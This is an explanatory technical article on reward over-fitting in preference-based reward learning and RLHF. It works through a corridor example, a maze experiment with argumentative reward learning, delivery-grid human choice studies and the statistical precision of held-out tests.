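# Reward over-fitting with very few human preferences, and how to detect it from policies and reward heatmaps

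## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what over-fitting means here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function, the formula that turns behaviour into numbers. For example, people can tell a good backflip from a bad one far more easily than they can define a good one in terms of joint angles. In preference-based reward learning, people choose the better behaviour in each pair they are shown, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent trains on the fitted function. Under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this method became a standard part of training chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers first teach a language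 model to follow requests, then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model.

Collecting human choices takes time and money, so the datasets are often small. A reward function can fit a small dataset, correctly predict further choices of the same kind, and still train an agent that does something nobody wanted. This is called reward over-fitting. It is easy to confuse with related problems, so a few terms are needed to tell them apart.

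### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger on square 5. The state is the square the robot stands on. Its two actions are left and right, and moving into a wall leaves it in place. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The owner wants the robot to spend its time on the charger, so the true reward, the reward function that expresses what the owner wants, is 1 for every step that ends on square 5 and 0 for every other step. Outside test settings, nobody has the true reward written down.

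A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Trajectory A starts on square 3 and goes right three times, reaching 4, then 5, then staying on 5 against the wall, for a return of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Trajectory B starts on square 4, goes right onto the charger, then left twice, for a return of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Often a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the return of A drops to 1.71 and that of B stays at 1.

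A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. In the corridor, the best policy is "go right everywhere". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

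### From choices to a reward

A comparison is one recorded choice, by a person or a simulated person, between two trajectories. The reward model is the network that computes the learned reward, a number for each state and action. Fitting it to comparisons requires some assumption about how rewards lead to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of learned rewards along trajectory A. Then

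P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

For returns of 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Under this model, a person picks the better trajectory about three times in four when the returns differ by 1, and picks each trajectory half the time when they are equal. In the second form of the formula, the probability depends only on the difference between the two returns.

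Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss on this comparison is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they chose B. A tie counts as half a choice for each. Widening the gap in favour of the chosen option lowers the loss to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but never to zero. A single comparison therefore has no best finite fit, and training on it alone widens the gap until something else stops it.

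### The 2017 procedure

Most later work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an iterative procedure to make the method work with deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots.

1. The current policy, random at first, acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from these trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declares them incomparable. Incomparable pairs drop out of the data.
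3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the sum of learned rewards, and the changed policy supplies new trajectories for step 1.

In the original system these steps ran side by side, with several safeguards. The learned reward was an average over an ensemble of networks, each with 1/e of the data (about 37%) held out for validation. Christiano and colleagues tuned the regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, to keep validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one mistaken click would not count as overwhelming evidence. The system prioritised pairs on which the networks disagreed, though in some tasks this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

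With 700 human comparisons per task, the trained policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in the simulated robot tasks. The Atari runs used 5,500 comparisons. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the domain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that language reward models with fewer than about 2,000 simulated comparisons hardly did better than chance.

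Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training turned out to matter. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the learned reward captured just part of the true one. On Pong, with 5,500 simulated comparisons, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on endlessly. The problem is coverage, which is how much of the space of states and actions the compared trajectories visit. Clips from early in training cover the states an early policy reaches, but the policy visits different states as it improves. This difference between the states in the comparisons and the states the trained policy visits is called distribution shift. The maze experiment in *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) also collected its sets of 100 and 200 human comparisons only once, from random trajectories.

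### What a comparison leaves open

A learned reward is usually checked by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of comparisons kept out of training that it predicts correctly. A prediction is correct if the preferred trajectory has the higher learned return, however small the difference. The held-out comparisons normally come from the same pool of trajectories as the training ones, so they test the reward in the same region of the state space. The test also differs from the reward's eventual use. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the learned reward is used to train an agent, not to compare trajectories, and that this discrepancy may lead to poor policies.

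The corridor shows how. Trajectory A consists of going right from squares 3, 4 and 5. Trajectory B consists of going right from 4, left from 5 and left from 4. "Right from 4" occurs in both and cancels. What remains is one constraint on four unknown numbers:

r(3, right) + r(5, right) − r(5, left) − r(4, left).

Under the true reward, this expression equals 1, all of it from r(5, right), the reward for staying on the charger. A different reward function that gives 1 for going right from square 3 and 0 for everything else also makes the expression equal 1, so the predicted choice probability is again 0.73 and the loss is identical. This false reward also passes a sensible held-out test, such as comparing a robot that goes right three times from square 3 with one that goes left three times. But an agent trained on it moves back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever, collecting a reward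 on every second step, and never charges.

This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which steps earned the preference. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that many reward functions give the preferred trajectory a higher return and yet disagree with the target reward on unseen data. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the learned rewards step by step for a robot arm closing a box and found them almost flat within each clip, even at the moments that mattered. They attribute this to the loss, which pushes two trajectories apart less strongly once the preferred one is ahead. They say the push stops, which is a little too strong, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A gap spread over every step also lowers the loss as much as an equal gap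 at the decisive step. In their tests with 100 comparisons, policies trained on this standard kind of reward model closed the box in only 1.6% of attempts but opened a drawer in 92.4%, so vague credit does not prevent success on every task.

Some of the freedom is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes both returns equally when the clips have equal length, which is why Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to average zero. Potential shaping is a broader harmless change. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over an endless trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which no policy can affect, so the optimal policy stays the same.

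Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain undetermined with unlimited comparisons. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and people compare trajectory pieces of every kind, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If people compare only whole trajectories from the starting states, the reward is determined only up to a form of potential shaping and arbitrary values on steps the agent can never reach. Neither ambiguity does harm as long as the environment stays the same. These results depend on noise in the choices, because the frequency of "wrong" choices reveals how much the options differ in reward. Perfectly consistent choices don't provide that information, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs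 pairs of reward functions that generate the same preferences but have different best actions. Skalse and colleagues leave small data sets to future work. With one comparison in the corridor, or a hundred in a maze, the learned reward can vary in many more ways than potential shaping allows.

### Four problems with similar names

| Term | Held-out comparisons | Policy trained on the learned reward |
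| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary over-fitting | Predicted worse than the training comparisons | Not part of the definition |
| Reward over-fitting | Predicted well or badly | Bad, because few comparisons left wrong values where the policy goes |
| Reward misidentification | Predicted well | Bad, whatever the amount of data |
| Over-optimisation | Not part of the definition | True reward falls as training on the learned reward goes on |

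In ordinary over-fitting, a model does well on its training data and badly on test data. Confusingly, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) calls this "reward overfitting", meaning that a reward model's test loss can worsen after a single pass through the data. Its toy example shows how this can lead to bad behaviour. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third only once. The third option wins that one comparison with probability 0.27 (1 minus the 0.73 above). If it does, the loss is minimised by making the third option's learned reward infinitely higher than the first's, so the policy picks the third option.

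Reward over-fitting, as defined at the start, means that the learned reward fits the few comparisons it was trained on, and perhaps similar ones, but is wrong in places the policy goes. Ward and colleagues use "over-fits" in roughly this way to describe a reward model trained on 100 human choices. The policy trained with that model learned only to move downwards.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, define reward misidentification as learning a reward that has low test error but leads to poor performance, under the true reward, when an agent optimises it. They found it with 52,326 simulated comparisons and test accuracies close to the training ones, and concluded that their model "does not overfit", which is right in the ordinary sense of the word. If a reward fitted to few comparisons has low test error but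 trains a bad policy, it can be described as either reward misidentification or reward over-fitting. More comparisons of the same kind might or might not fix it, and we can't tell which from test accuracy alone.

Over-optimisation happens during policy training. In the language-model experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large reward model replaced the human judge, and its score served as the true reward. During training against a smaller learned reward model, the true reward first rose and then fell. For one method, generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward, the true reward fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). A policy can therefore be good halfway through training and bad at the end, even though the learned reward function stays the same.

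Recent work tends to explain over-optimisation by distribution shift. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the reward model becomes inaccurate because the language model's answers stop resembling those in the comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's distribution.

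*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses "overfitting" in a different sense: someone tunes a hand-written reward to one learning algorithm or its settings, and the reward then works badly with others.

When the state space is small enough to draw, a plot can show wrong values directly. A reward heatmap colours each point in the state space by its learned reward. A best-action map shows the action with the highest learned reward at each point. Ward and colleagues drew both for their maze. For the false corridor reward, if each square were coloured by the higher of its two actions' rewards, only square 3 would be bright, and the charger would be dark. The best-action map would show "right" on square 3 and a tie everywhere else.

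## Experiments with small sets of human comparisons

Ward and colleagues ran their 2022 maze experiment to test their method, argumentative reward learning, which extends a few labels to thousands of pairs of trajectories. The reward that over-fitted came from the ordinary method, which was their baseline. The study was small and was presented as a recorded talk at a workshop, but they reported enough numbers to check whether a shortage of labels caused the failure.

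### The maze and its true reward

The maze is a square with sides of length 1 and randomly generated walls. The state is the agent's position, and the four actions move it up, right, down or left by 0.02, so crossing the whole square in a straight line takes 50 steps. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Write d for the straight-line distance from the agent's new position to the goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The true reward for a step is

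- 1 if d is at most 0.3;
- (1 − d)² − 0.1 if d is larger and the agent did not move;
- (1 − d)² otherwise.

A step that ends at distance 0.9 earns 0.01, and one that ends at distance 0.5 earns 0.25. Ward and colleagues spent about ten hours designing this formula and tuning the other settings. The formula does not account for walls between the agent and the goal, so a dead end near the goal earns more than a part of the correct route that is farther away.

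The experiments used 100 random trajectories of 20 steps each, from random starting positions. A person made 200 choices between two agents after watching short videos of them moving through the maze. A neural network then learned a reward for each position and action from 100 or 200 of these choices, using the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss.

The experiments used deep Q-learning to train three policies on each reward. In this method, a second network estimates the return that will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The experiments measured how far from the goal each policy was after 5, 10 and 15 minutes of training.

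### How 100 choices become 4,115

Argumentative reward learning borrows from argumentation theory, a branch of symbolic AI that represents a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. The method treats each trajectory as an argument about how to behave.

1. Compare every two trajectories step by step. If their positions at the same step are ever more than 0.2 apart, the two attack each other. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 4,115 did.
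2. Ask the person about a random sample of the attacking pairs.
3. Gather the trajectories into groups that have no attacks inside them and are as large as possible. A trajectory can belong to several groups.
4. Rank the groups. For any two groups, count the choices in which the person preferred a member of the first to a member of the second, and the choices that went the other way. The group with more wins ranks higher.
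5. Let the members inherit the ranking. Trajectory A beats trajectory B if A belongs to some group that outranks every group containing B.

The formal definition in step 3 also requires a group to attack every trajectory that attacks one of its members. Attacks in this maze are always mutual, so every group already meets this condition.

Suppose trajectories A1 and A2 wander around the top left corner, and B1, B2 and B3 around the bottom right. Six pairs combine an A with a B, and all six attack. The person compares three of these pairs, preferring A1 to B2, A2 to B3, and B1 to A1. The A group wins two to one, so all six pairs get the label "A is better", including A1 and B1, where the person preferred B1.

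The method works like a majority vote among neighbours. It can correct a mistaken click, but it assumes that trajectories in the same area deserve the same rank. This assumption can fail in a maze, where a gap of 0.2 is ten steps wide. A wall could run between two "similar" trajectories, with the open route on one side and a dead end on the other. The method also derives labels for 4,115 pairs from only 100 answers, or about 41 labels per answer. Some pairs of groups probably had no recorded choice between them, and the paper gives no rule for ranking those.

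Ward and colleagues also ran both methods with simulated choices generated from the true reward. When simulating choices for the spreading method, they ranked groups by the sum of their members' returns. Nearly all the rewards are positive, so this favours large groups, whatever the quality of their trajectories.

### Results

The table gives the average over the three policies trained on each reward. "Plain" means the ordinary method, and "spread" means the method described above. In the "repeated" rows, the person kept labelling new trajectories as the policy changed.

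| Reward | Comparisons used | Held-out accuracy | Distance after 5 min | After 10 min | After 15 min (± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | none | none | 0.725 | 0.654 | 0.646 ± 0 |
| Simulated, plain | 4,115 | 0.895 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 ± 0 |
| Simulated, spread | 4,115 | 0.954 | 0.766 | 0.675 | 0.746 ± 0.063 |
| Human, plain | 100 | 0.798 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 ± 0 |
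| Human, spread | 4,115 from 100 | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.632 | 0.689 ± 0.034 |
| Human, plain | 200 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.900 | 0.926 ± 0.027 |
| Human, spread | 4,115 from 200 | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.495 | 0.499 ± 0.027 |
| Human, repeated, plain | 131 | none | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.762 ± 0.050 |
| Human, repeated, spread | 773 | none | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 ± 0 |

The plain reward trained on 100 choices predicted about four in five held-out comparisons correctly. All three policies trained on it ended at a distance of 0.969, and longer training did not change this.

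Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of how close the trained policies got to the goal. Three rewards had accuracies between 0.893 and 0.896, but the policies trained on them ended at distances of 0.499, 0.841 and 0.926 from the goal. The spread reward from 100 choices had a lower accuracy, 0.847, but its policies ended closer than those trained on two of those three.

### What the heatmaps showed

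Ward and colleagues drew a reward heatmap and a best-action map for each of two rewards learned from 100 choices, the plain version and the spread version.

In the plain version, the researchers found that the reward was high for moving down near the starting position and poorly distributed over the rest of the maze. This explained why the policy only moved down, and they diagnosed over-fitting. In the spread version, they judged the reward to be more sensibly distributed and the best actions to be better.

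These are judgements by eye, and Ward and colleagues did not plot the true reward for comparison. Such a plot would have helped, because the step with the highest true reward often leads straight towards the goal and into a dead end, so even a perfect map of the highest-reward actions would not show the way out. Still, the heatmap and the policy agree on a specific detail. A high reward for one action in one place would produce this behaviour, whereas a training failure unrelated to the reward would match the heatmap only by coincidence.

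### How much of the maze the comparisons covered

At the agent's step size, the square has 50 × 50 = 2,500 positions. With four actions at each, the reward model has to learn about 10,000 values correctly. The 100 trajectories contain 100 × 20 = 2,000 state-action samples, so the comparisons covered at most about a fifth of the state-action pairs. Random walks lower this share by retracing their steps, and walls raise it slightly by removing some positions.

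The person did not judge all of these samples either. In a random draw of 100 pairs, about 13 of the 100 trajectories would not appear, which leaves roughly 1,700 samples. A draw of 200 pairs would miss only about two trajectories. After that, more labels on the same trajectories cover almost no new places, though they add information about the places already covered.

Each trajectory also stays close to where it starts. If every step goes in a random direction, 20 steps take the agent only about 0.09 from its starting point, less than a tenth of the way across the maze. The method asked only about pairs that were more than 0.2 apart at some step, so the person mostly compared short walks in different parts of the maze. These comparisons give information about which areas are better, but at every step a policy has to choose the best of four moves that end within 0.04 of each other. The network's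 values for those moves, and for the four fifths of the maze that no trajectory visited, depended on how it happened to generalise.

### Was the shortage of labels to blame?

Some of the evidence supports the diagnosis of over-fitting to 100 labels. The heatmap matched the policy, and spreading the same 100 choices lowered the final distance from 0.969 to 0.689 with the same trajectories and policy training. The person's answers therefore contained enough information to learn a better reward than the plain method found.

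But distance is a poor score in a maze because, as Ward and colleagues warn, an agent may have to move away from the goal to get deeper into the maze. They therefore also marked each run as good or bad according to whether the agent moved "meaningfully", but they give no criterion for this. They also don't report how far the agent started from the goal, so it's hard to say how much progress any of the distances represents.

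The policy trained on the true reward ended 0.646 from the goal, where a step earns about 0.13. No policy in the table ended, on average, within 0.3 of the goal, where a step earns 1. Policies trained on the spread reward from 200 choices got closer to the goal than the policy trained on the true reward. The true reward ignores walls, which may have led the agent into a dead end, or 15 minutes of deep Q-learning may not have been enough to find the best policy. In either case, a large final distance does not by itself prove that the learned reward is bad.

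The plain reward from 4,115 simulated choices is the strongest evidence that too few labels can't be the whole explanation. It had 41 times as many labels as the over-fitted reward and an accuracy of 0.895, but its policies still stopped at 0.841 in every run. The simulated choices came from the same 100 trajectories, though, so the extra labels did not improve coverage. They also came from a formula that ignores walls, whereas a person watching the video can see that one agent is heading for an opening and the other for a dead end. This may partly explain why 200 human choices, once spread, led to better policies than 4,115 simulated ones.

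Comparisons of short trajectories may also be a poor way to teach an agent to reach a particular place. In other mazes, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that 15 simulated comparisons were enough for an easy layout but not for a harder one. It suggests that the destination matters more than the path in such tasks.

The repeated runs also suggest that coverage matters. Each round of trajectories started from the same position and came from the latest policy, and the person labelled ten random pairs per round for 15 minutes. With 131 choices, the plain method reached 0.762, better than with 200 choices or 4,115 simulated ones on the fixed trajectories. New trajectories from the latest policy seem to have helped more than extra labels on old ones, but there was only one such run, so the result may be partly due to chance.

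With spreading, the repeated run ended at a distance of 0.969, the same as the over-fitted reward. Ward and colleagues were surprised by this, and they note that the two repeated runs shared neither trajectories nor human choices, so the comparison between them is rough. The similarity threshold may partly explain the result. Two random 20-step walks from the same starting point end up only about 0.12 apart on average. If the threshold was still 0.2, most early pairs would have counted as similar, leaving few to ask the human about. The 773 comparisons reported in 15 minutes probably include spread labels, since otherwise the human would have made a choice almost every second.

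The accuracies are hard to interpret because Ward and colleagues don't report the size of the test set, which trajectories it contained, or who or what labelled it. Without the size, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.798 and 0.847 could be chance. The source of the labels may matter more. If the spread rewards were tested on spread labels, a high accuracy would mean only that the network had learned the output of the spreading method, which is smoother than a person's raw choices and probably easier to predict.

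The standard deviations also reflect only differences in policy training, because the three runs in each row of the table use the same reward model. The 0.969 "in every run" therefore comes from three policies trained on one bad reward. It is unknown how often another 100 choices, or another random initialisation of the reward network, would have produced the same failure.

### Human choices in a delivery grid

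A larger dataset allows a better estimate of how often small samples fail. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected human choices in a task where a van has to reach a destination on a 10 × 10 grid. Arriving gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the task. Every other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin on a square adds 1 to the reward and a roadblock subtracts 1.

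Knox and colleagues recruited people online, taught them the reward values as amounts of money, let them drive the van, and then asked each person to compare about 40 to 50 pairs of three-step trajectories. Of 143 people, 58 did badly on a quiz about the task, and another 35 preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Excluding both groups left 1,812 choices from 50 people. Removing the people who preferred hitting a sheep required knowing the reward in advance, so these choices are probably cleaner than most.

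The study compared two assumptions about how people choose. The first is the usual one, that people favour the trajectory with the higher sum of rewards, called the partial return. The second is that they favour the trajectory with less regret, meaning that its moves fall less far short of the best possible ones. When moves have no random effects, the regret of a trajectory is

value of its first state − (sum of its rewards + value of its last state),

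where the value of a state is the return that the best policy would collect from there. The choice probability comes from the same formula as before, with minus the regret in place of the return.

Suppose a van is five moves from its destination on ordinary road. In one trajectory it drives two squares towards the destination, and in another it drives two squares away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. But the first trajectory has a regret of 0, since both moves were the best available. The second has a regret of 4, because the van ends up seven moves away when it could have been three. The regret model predicts that people choose the first trajectory 98% of the time.

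The regret model fit real human choices better than the partial return model did. Its average cross-entropy loss on held-out choices was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

To see how many choices are needed to learn a good policy, they randomly divided the 1,812 choices into equal parts and learned a separate reward from each. They then computed the best policy for each learned reward with value iteration, a planning method that is nearly exact in a grid this small. Unlike in the maze, a bad result here can't be blamed on poor policy training. They scored policies under the true reward, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best policy, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

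| Choices per learned reward | Result |
| --- | --- |
| About 181, 362, 906 or all 1,812 | Both models always gave near-optimal policies |
| About 91 or 36 | Regret gave near-optimal policies more often (p = 0.007 and p = 0.003 for the difference in scores) |
| About 18 | Regret gave near-optimal policies more often, but the difference in scores could be chance (p = 0.076) |

With fewer than 100 human choices, some samples led to good policies and others did not, and the assumed model of choice affected how many did. Small samples remained a risk even when the assumed model was correct. In simulations on 100 randomly generated delivery grids, when choices followed the partial return model exactly, learning with that model gave near-optimal policies on 52 grids from 10 comparisons, 80 from 100 and 91 from 3,000. When the regret model was used both to generate the choices and to learn from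 them, the figures were 66, 90 and 96.

The delivery grid needed fewer than 200 choices, while 200 plainly used choices in the maze left the agent at a distance of 0.926. This is probably because the grid's reward had fewer values to learn. Knox and colleagues described it with six numbers, one for each feature of the grid, so 181 choices amount to about 30 per number. Whatever the model learns about brick on one square applies to every brick square. They found no sign of ordinary over-fitting with this simple reward, but warned that a more complex one might need held-out data to guard against it. The maze network had no such features, and 200 choices amount to one for every 50 combinations of position and action.

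### When 1,437 choices were not enough

The worst failure in the delivery grid happened with a large sample. From the 1,437 choices that Knox and colleagues collected in the first of two rounds, the partial return model learned a reward whose policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the policy from the regret model's reward scored 0.999.

The cause was that comparisons between equally long trajectories can't detect a constant added to the reward for every move. In the first round, the two trajectories in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so a learned reward could be too high by 2 on every move, giving 1 instead of −1 for driving on ordinary road. Such an error is harmless in a task that never ends, but the delivery task ends on arrival. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in planning, driving around forever is worth 1,000 and arriving is worth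 about 52, so the best policy under this reward never delivers anything.

No number of held-out comparisons of the same kind can reveal the error. The second round therefore added a few hundred choices of other kinds, including pairs in which the task ended earlier in one trajectory than in the other, with the reward after the ending fixed at zero. With these choices, the partial return model became near-optimal. When Knox and colleagues removed only the pairs with early endings, the score fell back to −12.7. The regret model did not require these pairs, because a constant that changes which moves are best also changes the regret and therefore the predicted choices.

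A second test applied the learned rewards to 100 other grids with the same true reward but different layouts. Rewards learned from about 362 choices had always produced near-optimal policies on the original grid, but some failed on the new ones. A good policy in one environment therefore does not prove that the learned reward is right everywhere, since a wrong value for brick, for example, may do no damage until a layout puts brick on the best route. At both about 91 and about 362 choices, the partial return model failed roughly twice as often as the regret model, although the overall scores did not differ significantly (p > 0.2).

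### Changing how people choose

If the learning method assumes the wrong model of choice, researchers can either use a better model or change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach with new participants in the delivery grid, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (first posted in 2025 and revised in April 2026). They tried to change how people turned their goals for the van into choices, not the goals themselves.

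In one experiment, some participants saw the partial return or the regret of each trajectory while they chose. Their answers followed the displayed quantity more closely than those of a control group. Learning from small samples produced near-optimal policies more often when the learning method assumed that preferences follow the displayed quantity. This works only as a demonstration, because the displayed numbers come from the true reward, which nobody has in practice.

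A simpler intervention changed only the question people were asked. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which directs people towards partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which directs them towards regret. The effect on their choices was small, and statistically significant only for partial return. Even so, both new questions led to near-optimal policies more often than the control question did. In a version of the grid where tunnels sent the van to random places, the question about decision-making helped with larger samples but not with smaller ones.

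Training people to calculate either regret or partial return had a stronger effect on their choices. Training on regret also improved the policies. With training on partial return, people's choices fitted the assumed model much better than the control group's did, but the learned rewards gave near-optimal policies less often, so a better fit again came with worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse policies to partial return leaving part of the reward undetermined, the same kind of problem that ruined the first-round rewards. The training and question experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group, and the conclusions about policies come from comparing curves by eye, without a significance test.

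## Theory: why a reward can pass its test and still choose badly

In the maze, it was hard to tell how much damage the learned reward did, because policy training was weak and the true reward ignored walls. Problems with three or four options avoid these complications. The best option is obvious, the policy picks the option with the highest learned reward, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

### One wrong label

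In the earlier three-option example from Zhu and colleagues, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the fitted reward of option 3 depends on a single comparison with option 1. The label for that comparison is wrong with probability 0.27. When it is wrong, the fitted reward of option 3 rises towards infinity and the policy picks option 3.

If the label is right, the reward of option 3 drops towards minus infinity instead. This is inaccurate but harmless, because the policy should avoid option 3 anyway. Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons with option 2, so their fitted rewards differ by about 1, as they should.

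More data would fix this if the proportions stayed the same. The rare pair would come up about 100 times in 100,000 comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones when the proportions are fixed. To prove that failure can persist, they make the pair rarer as the dataset grows, so that each of the n comparisons has a 1/n probability of being the rare one. For n of 500 or more, the dataset contains exactly one rare comparison with probability at least 0.36, and that comparison's label is wrong with probability above 0.26. At least 9% of datasets therefore lead to the bad choice, however large n is. In about 37% of datasets, option 3 never appears, so its reward stays at its initial value.

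The construction imitates problems with about as many unknown values as comparisons and very uneven coverage. The maze had even less data per unknown value, with 200 choices for about 10,000 combinations of position and action. The risk of choosing a bad option also grows with the number of rarely compared options. If ten options with a true reward of 0 are each compared once with option 1, the probability that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. Picking the highest learned reward then means picking one of those winners.

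The wrong label misleads the policy only after many training steps, so stopping early helps. If all rewards start equal, then after one step of gradient descent each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 has 731 − 269 − 1 = 461, option 3 has 1 and option 2 has −462, so the policy correctly picks option 1 despite the wrong label. With a step size of 1, the gap between options 1 and 2 comes within 1% of its final value after about 10 steps, whereas option 3 needs roughly 600 steps to overtake option 1. Zhu and colleagues offer the one-step result as a reason why training a reward model for only one or two passes through the data works well. One drawback is that, after one step, an option that won 550 of 1,000 comparisons ranks above one that won 10 out of 10.

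### What a held-out test would show

Suppose the single label was wrong, and someone tests the ruined reward on new comparisons in the same proportions. On the common pair, the ruined reward and the true reward make the same prediction, which is right 73.11% of the time. (Even the true reward can't do better, because people's choices are noisy.) On the rare pair, the true reward is still right 73.11% of the time and the ruined one only 26.89%. Overall, the ruined reward scores

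(1,000 × 0.7311 + 0.2689) / 1,001 = 0.7306,

compared with 0.7311 for the true reward.

Cross-entropy loss is more sensitive because it depends on how confident a wrong prediction is. The table shows the expected results for two sizes of error, where the gap is the learned reward of option 3 minus that of option 1.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.7311 | 0.582 |
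| Ruined reward, gap of 10 | 0.7306 | 0.589 |
| Ruined reward, gap of 1,000 | 0.7306 | 1.312 |

As the gap grows, accuracy stays the same but the loss grows without limit. The loss can only reveal the error, though, if the test set includes the rare pair. A test set of 100 comparisons includes it about 10% of the time, and one of 1,000 about 63% of the time. Even if it is included, its new label might be wrong in the same way as the old one, and the test would then favour the ruined reward.

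The average loss can also hide the problem. With 1,000 test comparisons, it varies by about 0.014 by chance, twice the effect of a gap of 10. Listing the loss for each comparison would work better, because a single loss of 10 stands out among losses of 0.3 and 1.3. However, one of the safeguards in the 2017 procedure of Christiano and colleagues weakens this check. The model assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss for any comparison at −ln 0.05, or about 3.

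### How precise is a small test?

Held-out accuracy is the fraction of test comparisons that the reward predicts correctly, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of comparisons. An accuracy of 0.80 on 100 comparisons has a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% interval of 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±0.08. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 takes about 6,100 comparisons, and narrowing it to the difference between 0.7306 and 0.7311 takes about 3.5 million.

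The usual interval is also slightly too narrow for small samples, and it has zero width if every prediction is right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0.71 to 0.87 for 80 correct predictions out of 100. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval performed best on simulated yes-or-no results.

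In the maze, the two rewards had accuracies of 0.798 and 0.847. If each reward had its own independent test set, each set would need roughly 470 comparisons for that gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Testing both rewards on the same comparisons might require fewer.

All these figures assume independent comparisons, but comparisons often share trajectories. If 100 comparisons come from 20 trajectories, each trajectory appears in ten of them on average, and one misjudged trajectory can cause several wrong predictions. For example, with 20 groups of five comparisons and a correlation of 0.25 between results in the same group, the variance doubles and the interval widens from ±0.08 to ±0.11. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for grouped data also gives unreliable intervals in small samples.

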